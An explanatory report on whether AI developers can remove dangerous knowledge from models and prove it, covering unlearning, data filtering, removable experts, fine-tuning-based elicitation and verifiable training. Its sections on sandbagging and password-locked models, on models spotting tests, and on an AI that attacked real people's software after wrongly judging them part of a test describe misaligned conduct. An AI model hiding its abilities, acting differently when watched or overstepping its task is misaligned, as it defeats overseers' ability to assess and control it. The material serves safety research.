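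The knowledge can even return by accident. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 35 billion weights, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The model's biosecurity score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, compared with 83.2 percent before RMU. A company could therefore restore most of the missing knowledge just by adapting the model for customer service.

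### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning last by rehearsing the tampering in advance. Their method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), starts with a model that has already gone through some form of unlearning. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, measures how much hazardous knowledge has returned, and adjusts the weights the model had before the attack so that the same attack would recover less. The developer repeats this 750 times. In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise:

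λ₁ × average over simulated attacks of D(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × K(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. D is small if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous ability, and K is small if the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between D and K.

The choice of D mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacked model's predictions as wrong as possible, but this worked only for the first few steps of an attack, after which the model recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text worked better.

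With this version, the biosecurity score averaged 35.2 percent after the fine-tuning tests, compared with 28.1 percent before them. The chemical and cybersecurity scores also stayed near the level of guessing. But the method lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a lot to ask of a developer whose competitors would not accept the same loss. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9 percent of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent without TAR.

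With TAR, developers can rehearse only the attacks they think of. Tamirisa and colleagues found it less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that had not been rehearsed, though they expected to be able to patch such gaps. O'Brien and colleagues later decided not to use TAR even for comparison. They described it as expensive and delicate, and cited two other groups who had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and general abilities.

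### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

RMU and TAR both produce a modified version of the original weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why this is a problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, so it seemed to have forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster, because some trace of Korean had survived in its weights.

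Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. AI companies already use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their large models. It passes on the behaviour that the new model is trained to imitate, but not the hidden remains of other abilities.

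This suggests a practical method in which a developer applies ordinary unlearning to a model and then distils the result into a fresh one. In the experiments, the fresh models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned originals, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The results depended on the quality of the unlearning, and were weaker when RMU had already damaged the arithmetic skills the model was supposed to keep.

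Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × s × random noise

Setting m to zero leaves the weights unchanged, while values close to one leave almost nothing of the original. The strength of the noise is set by s. More damage made the unlearning more durable but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

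These figures come from models with about 100 million weights and from abilities, such as Korean, that are easy to separate from the rest. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, the method made hazardous knowledge slower to return but reduced general knowledge by 4.88 percentage points, and competing methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled the model on too little text, equal to 0.015 percent of its original training data. A large developer could use far more text, but none has published such a test.

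### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on data filtering, training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

The filter's first stage flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which another AI model had compiled from scientific papers related to biological threats. More than 90 percent of documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and released those it classified as harmless. The two stages together added less than 1 percent to the computation for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of those in the main training set.

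The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. On the harder version of the biosecurity test, which did not list possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance. The best methods applied after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of those methods, did not restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

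In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, the models' margin over random guessing fell by 33 percent. For example, a score of 40 percent on a four-choice test would drop to 35. The filter did not noticeably harm useful abilities, but a reduction of one third is far from enough to make a model incapable of harmful uses.

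Any filter misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98 percent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer that wants to miss very little must therefore discard a good deal of harmless science. Mostly harmless documents can also contain dangerous sentences.

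Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored close to chance. It did slightly worse in general biology but no worse in other subjects.

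Developers can combine filtering with refusal training. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise medical questions without knowing medicine because it can easily tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

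In 2025 researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, the DNA model trained without certain viral genomes, on some of the missing data. The model regained part of its ability to predict such sequences, including those of viruses it had still not seen. The recovery was limited, and on one task the model did only a little better than guessing. Still, the recovery suggests that a filtered biological model can regain some useful ability from a fairly small amount of data, so O'Brien and colleagues' result for text may not carry over to such models.

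### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

A developer may want to keep the dangerous knowledge for its own use or for approved researchers. If it filters that knowledge out of the training data, it has to train a second model to keep it. Alternatively, the developer can let one model learn everything but store the dangerous knowledge in a separate part. During training, the developer controls which weights each piece of text can change. Text containing dangerous knowledge changes only a small reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training.

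*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, using just 20 virology-related terms to choose which tokens to direct to the reserved weights. After the researchers removed those weights and retrained the model on some virology text, its prediction error had risen by 0.182 on hazardous biology text and by 0.032 on general educational text. The method separated the two kinds of knowledge, though not perfectly.

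Shilov and colleagues refined the idea and trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, aiming to remove knowledge of biology. They reserved about 1.6 percent of the processing units in one part of each layer, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. They switched off the reserved weights for some of the other text so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining text, which might have contained some unlabelled biology.

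This method handles unlabelled text better than filtering does. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in full. But once a model has begun to store a subject in its reserved weights, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

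The method now works on somewhat larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models of 50 million to 5 billion weights with separate removable modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and larger models lost more of the targeted ability.

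Jin and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, made the idea work for Qwen3.5, a model that had already finished training. Like DeepSeek's V3, Qwen3.5 consists largely of experts. They added eight more experts to each layer, moved hazardous knowledge into them through further training, and then removed those experts. They then applied a mild form of RMU to the remaining model. Its biosecurity score fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, and its general knowledge score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent.

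In the headline result, the biosecurity score rose only to 42.8 percent after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. For that test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the added experts in place and removed them afterwards, as a developer would when preparing a model for release. Someone who downloads the released model does not have those experts and has to fine-tune what remains. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without the experts, the score rose to 63.0 percent. That is still much better than RMU alone, but more than half of the lost knowledge came back, even though the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with biology.

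Another problem with removable parts is that whoever keeps them can put them back, which was also Russia's concern about the American bombers. Returning the added experts to the stripped model raised its biosecurity score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. A company might consider this an advantage, because it can give approved users the full model and everybody else a restricted one. A rival government would notice that the developer's home state still had access to the full model. The file of removed experts would also be an obvious target for thieves.

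### How long each kind of removal lasted

The experiments used different models, data and measures, so their results are only roughly comparable.

| Tested by | Method | Weights in the model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | RMU | 8 billion | Mostly 500 steps | Biosecurity score rose from 31 to 65 percent |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | TAR | 8 billion | Mostly 500 steps | Score rose from 28 to 35 percent |
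| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning, then distillation | 100 million | 500 steps | Relearning almost as slow as after filtering in the best cases |
| Shilov and colleagues | RMU | 254 million | 13 million tokens of biology | Biology fully restored |
| Shilov and colleagues | Strict filtering | 254 million | 92 million tokens of biology | Biology fully restored |
| Shilov and colleagues | Removable weights | 254 million | 92 million tokens of biology | Biology fully restored |
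| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens on biological threats | Still substantially resistant |
| Jin and colleagues | RMU | 35 billion | 250 million tokens without life science | Score rose from 44 to 78 percent |
| Jin and colleagues | Removable experts, cut out before fine-tuning | 35 billion | 250 million tokens without life science | Score rose from 32 to 63 percent |

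When researchers compared methods on the same model, keeping knowledge out or confining it lasted longer than RMU, but the size of the advantage varied widely. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, restoring biology knowledge took about seven times as much text after strict filtering as after RMU. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, the ratio was 13 when they removed individual tokens but only 1.5 when they filtered whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents but got a much stronger result, perhaps partly because of the subject. Rathi and Radford targeted medicine, a broad field that appears throughout ordinary writing, while O'Brien and colleagues targeted the narrower subject of biological threats and deliberately removed more than necessary.

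Even the best result comes from a test with a small budget. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. It used 305 million tokens, about one 1,800th of the text used to train the model originally. The test is good evidence that the model would resist a casual user, and perhaps a small group with little money. A state could spend thousands of times as much, and nobody has reported how much fine-tuning would overcome the resistance.

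Removing dangerous abilities from a model offers limited protection because an attacker may be able to get them from another model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because it could use that money to train its own model without safeguards. If another developer has released a similar model without filtering, the attacker can use that one instead. One company's filtering therefore does little to limit dangerous knowledge unless other developers of comparable open models do the same.

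Removal may also be easier to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models lost more medical ability, but needed less fine-tuning to recover it, as a share of the computation used to train them. RMU weakened even faster as models grew, so filtering still looked better. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, though, and DeepSeek's V3 has more than 350 times as many.

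### Information from outside the model

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract at hand, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, one of the methods applied after training, was better at preventing this. Like RMU, it scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, so the model has trouble using that text even when it is in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering made up for some of the weaknesses of each, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

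O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little by finding information with a search tool, because a person could find the same information without the model. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is less convincing for a model that can collect hundreds of documents, explain them to a novice and suggest why an experiment failed. AI systems increasingly do their own research with search tools, so what a model remembers from training matters less than it did when these researchers designed their tests.

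For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. The developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give approved scientists access to a separate database that supplies it. Other users would have the same model without the database.

### Rebuilding what was removed

A capable model might also work out missing knowledge from what it still knows. The methods of virology rest on general biology and chemistry, which developers want the model to keep. Rathi and Radford point out that some training text can improve an ability without containing any of the knowledge a filter looks for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the abilities a model develops.

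The published experiments cannot show how much filtered knowledge a strong model could work out for itself, because the filtered models were small and weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the biosecurity test. Such models can recall facts but do little original reasoning. The much stronger models of late 2026 might rebuild part of what a filter removed, particularly if they can reason at length. Practical laboratory knowledge, which people often learn from experience and never write down, is probably harder to derive than textbook facts.

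Removing more of the surrounding field would make rebuilding harder, but it would also erase more useful knowledge, including some that a public-health agency would need. After RMU, the models tested by Li and colleagues kept most of their college biology but lost much of their introductory virology. Jin and colleagues tested one model after RMU alone and again after also removing its added experts. It scored 85.8 percent on ten biology and health subjects with RMU alone and 68.2 percent with the experts also removed, while its scores on everything else differed by about one point at most.

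The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It therefore suits biology, where much of the dangerous material belongs to recognisable specialities, better than cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs, so removing that skill would ruin one of the most valuable uses of AI. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved professionals access to the unrestricted model, which would control who can use the ability instead of removing it.

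### What developers do in practice

Most leading developers use some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. In describing the open-weight model it released in August 2025, OpenAI said it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). This is the clearest case of a large developer filtering data for a model that anyone can download.

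Data filtering is far from universal. O'Brien had seen little about it from the developers of open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Developers of closed models can also screen requests and answers, so they have less need to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself.

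No leading developer has published evidence that would let an outsider treat filtering as proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several of them had said about filtering by August 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive", and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. A foreign government would therefore have to judge the finished model by testing it.

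## Testing whether a model lacks an ability

One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked the wrong way, withheld a tool it needed or stopped too soon.

Statistics can settle only the last of these doubts. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of independent attempts has only about a 5 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row, so 300 straight failures are fairly good evidence that the model's success rate is below 1 percent. A patient user could still exploit an ability that rare. The result also applies only to the prompts and tools the testers used, and a different prompt might work every time.

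### Fine-tuning a model to estimate its worst case

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Testers reword questions, show the model worked examples, give it tools such as a web browser and let it try many times. If a developer plans to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this reason for fine-tuning the company's open-weight models before release.

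In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools on the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion weights.

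One further stage of training was enough to cut refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero, and it preserved the model's scores on general tests. The researchers then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

In biology, the fine-tuning made a large difference on a test that asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 percent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the experts. An inspector who tested only the released version would have wrongly concluded that the model completely lacked the ability. However, the model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

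The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of the time. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two scored about the same. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the threshold either.

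Fine-tuning the model for hacking achieved little. It had never refused these tests, and it failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level contest problems. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

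The tests also gave some evidence that filtering the training data had removed little of the model's ability in biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related parts of the data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

This design is much better than counting refusals, but it estimates the worst that a well-funded private group could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also gave more weight than in earlier releases to whether the model added to the danger from models already available. That comparison is sensible for a company deciding on a release, but a state that claims incapacity has to show what its model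 cannot do, whatever other models can do. It would also have to state how much fine-tuning the claim allows for, since a model that still lacks an ability after $100 of fine-tuning may gain it after $1 million.

### Models that hide an ability

OpenAI's testers wanted the model to do well, but a government passing off a capable model as a weakened one would want it to do badly and could train it to. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

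*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that researchers trained to hide an ability. Each model answered like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, which by default was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers also trained the models to stay weak when they saw a wrong password. Because the researchers knew the models had the ability, they could measure how well various methods recovered it without the password.

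Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden skill, and a few good examples were often enough to restore it fully. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also unlock others, even ones behind a different password. When no examples were available and the model's answers could only be scored, reinforcement learning still often recovered the ability. These results are encouraging for inspectors who can fine-tune the model, but those who can only ask it questions would have to guess the password.

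*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later contest in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried to detect such models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given its password, to ensure that it had kept the ability. The difference also had to be too large to be due to chance on 100 questions. The red team could design honest models to look suspicious.

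AISI evaluated ten detection methods in this way, and the blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods based on the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker model well. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising, but the red team could also make them give wrong results. Fine-tuning again did best, as training on one correct example of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance.

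Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. This is a serious problem for an inspector trying to prove bad faith. It matters less for a claim of incapacity, because a model that can learn a prohibited skill from one example is not incapable of it, even if it lacked the skill before.

The method still requires a correct example. Inspectors can easily write one for an exam question, but they may not have one for a weapon that nobody has built. Even if they did, they would have good reasons not to bring it to a rival's laboratory.

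The red team trained its models directly to underperform, which made the contest harder in one way than testing current models, because a current model that underperformed without such training might reveal this in its written reasoning. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but found no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. That finding is about a year old. It also provides little reassurance about a dishonest state, which could deliberately make its model underperform.

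### When a model suspects a test

Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI ran an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave, on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

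OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise a test too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal that a scenario is a test.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found strong signs of this in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

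A model that believes it is being tested won't necessarily hide its dangerous abilities. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people's software during an AISI hacking test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. The model tended to behave more dangerously when it believed it was in a simulation. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies.

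Suspicion still weakens a negative result, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an inspector initially thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. Let *h* be the chance that a model with the ability fails the test anyway. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is:

*h* ÷ (1 + *h*)

If only 10 percent of capable models would fail the test, a failure reduces the chance that the model has the ability from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If half of capable models would fail because they underperform when a prompt looks like a test, the same failure reduces the chance only to 33 percent. The inspector usually does not know *h*, the share of capable models that would fail, so the more reason there is to think that models adjust their answers during tests, the weaker a failure is as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

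A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it is hiding an ability. A model that lacks the ability can recognise a test just as well, and a model that notices a test may still try its best. If nearly every model suspects nearly every test, suspicion does not help an inspector tell capable models from incapable ones. Fine-tuning is again the better check, because it rewards correct answers and so counteracts any habit of holding back.

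### What theory says about hidden abilities and erased data

Two theoretical results set limits on what an inspector can learn from a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies dishonest developers of classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A back door here is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering the input.

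The first result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester is limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, no such tester with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one. In the second result, even a tester who can read the whole model and its training data cannot tell whether the back door is there, but the proof applies only to certain simple kinds of network and depends on more specialised cryptographic assumptions.

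Neither proof is about large language models or about concealing a body of knowledge such as virology. But the first shows that a password lock can in principle withstand any amount of questioning, so passing a question-and-answer test is not enough to establish incapacity if the developer may be dishonest. The second rules out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will reveal what questioning misses, though inspection could still work on a real language model. Fine-tuning has opened the locks that researchers have tried so far, but Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a back door can survive further training of the usual kind.

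*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) addresses a privacy problem in which someone asks a company to delete their record and wants proof that its model has unlearned it. Training on different data can produce the same weights, apart from the small numerical differences that occur whenever a developer repeats a training run. A company could therefore claim to have unlearned a record without changing the model, and nobody could refute the claim from the weights. A log of the training run has the same weakness, because the company might be able to name other data that would have produced the same training step. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is about the procedure it followed.

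Baluta and colleagues (2023) replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the argument depends on how much numerical error the auditor accepts. When they required an exact match, they proved for every stage they sampled from their training runs that no other data would have produced it.

Thudi and colleagues' result concerns which records a developer used, not what the model can do. If two datasets produce identical weights, the model has the same abilities whichever one the developer used, so the result gives no reason to fear that the weights contain hidden dangerous knowledge. It does mean that a verifier cannot confirm a claim such as "we left out the virology papers" by examining the finished model, and needs evidence from the training itself.

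### Evidence from the training process

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers provide a proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier the data in the order it was used, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. The verifier picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

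The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, because the back door in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result can be planted by manipulating those numbers without changing the data. Another check, which takes less computation, uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text for a short time after training on it. The model will not show this effect on text that the developer lists but never used.

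The researchers tested the method mainly on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 124 million weights, and on published models with up to a billion weights. The method caught all the attacks known from earlier research. It was less suited to detecting a small amount of undeclared data, which might be enough to plant a back door.

Partial re-running has the same weakness. Suppose a developer divides its log into 1,800 stretches and falsifies 5 percent of them. A verifier who repeats 60 stretches at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. If the developer falsifies only one stretch, the chance drops to about 3 percent, and the verifier would have to repeat 1,710 stretches to reach 95 percent. The longest fine-tuning test by O'Brien and colleagues used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and most unlearning methods fail after much less fine-tuning. The verifier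 should therefore always repeat the last stretches, where late fine-tuning would have the most effect, and still test the finished model.

Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so an honest re-run may not match the log exactly. The verifier then has to accept small discrepancies, which leave room for the substitutions that Thudi and colleagues described. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) removed the discrepancies for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, so that their training runs matched exactly on three types of Nvidia chip.

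All of this requires the developer to reveal its data and code to whoever repeats the training. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports such proofs for an image model with 10 million weights. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. DeepSeek's V3 has about 67,000 times as many weights as the image model.

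### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a compliant model for testing and then run a different one. The first safeguard is a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so testers can record the hash of the weights they examined and compare it with the hash of the file in the data centre.

The comparison identifies a file on a disk, but the verifier also has to know that the chips loaded that file. A chip could attest to the hash of its loaded weights, but this is reliable only if nobody has extracted the chip's keys.

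Outsiders can also check whether a service is running a particular model by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, which had up to 70 billion weights. At 11 of them, the answers differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. The differences do not prove dishonesty, since a provider might compress a model to save money. The method works on fairly large models, but a dishonest operator could defeat it by sending inspectors' questions to the approved model and other users' questions to a different one.

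Cryptography can link a particular answer to a particular set of weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion weights had done a calculation correctly. That is fast enough for spot checks but far too slow to run on every customer's request.

Even a perfect match covers only the model's weights. The same model may do more with a search tool, better instructions or more attempts, so testers would also have to record those conditions.

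### A cap on overall ability

Testing for one ability at a time is slow, and testers may not think of every dangerous one. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable models become in general. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

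Perplexity measures how well it predicts. The tester takes text the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

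On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the measure as part of a broader call for limits on superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and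 149 on a general measure of capability. Kaplan also thinks a cap on loss would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If that pattern held under a cap, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the pattern would hold for closed models, or once companies had no other way to improve their models.

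Developers have a reason to game a test used to enforce a cap, because a poor score helps their model stay within it. The owner of an Open Skies camera had the same incentive, since a worse result meant permission to fly lower. Developers can make a model predict unseen text worse than its abilities allow, though they can't easily make it predict better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, however capable it is.

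Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They also expect good-faith disputes about what counts as gaming when a company changes how it divides text into tokens. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out any ability the company has obscured. So a perplexity cap would need the same kind of elicitation as a test for a single ability.

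Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap if a reasonable third party administers it, because even an incomplete limit would slow development and companies could improve the limit later. Their main reservation is about the cap ending, because companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run. A company that broke the agreement could then apply them all at once, and its breakout time might be little more than the length of one training run.

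## Inspecting limited hardware without exposing secrets

Outsiders would have to read a developer's training code and data to audit a perplexity cap. Checking a hardware limit can reveal much less, perhaps only how many chips a data centre has and what connects them. But governments consider even that sensitive, and an inspector counting chips may see much more.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes such inspections in a complete draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but existing models would stay in use. A technical body would coordinate inspections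 under an Executive Council, initially made up of only those two governments.

### An inspection from declaration to anomaly

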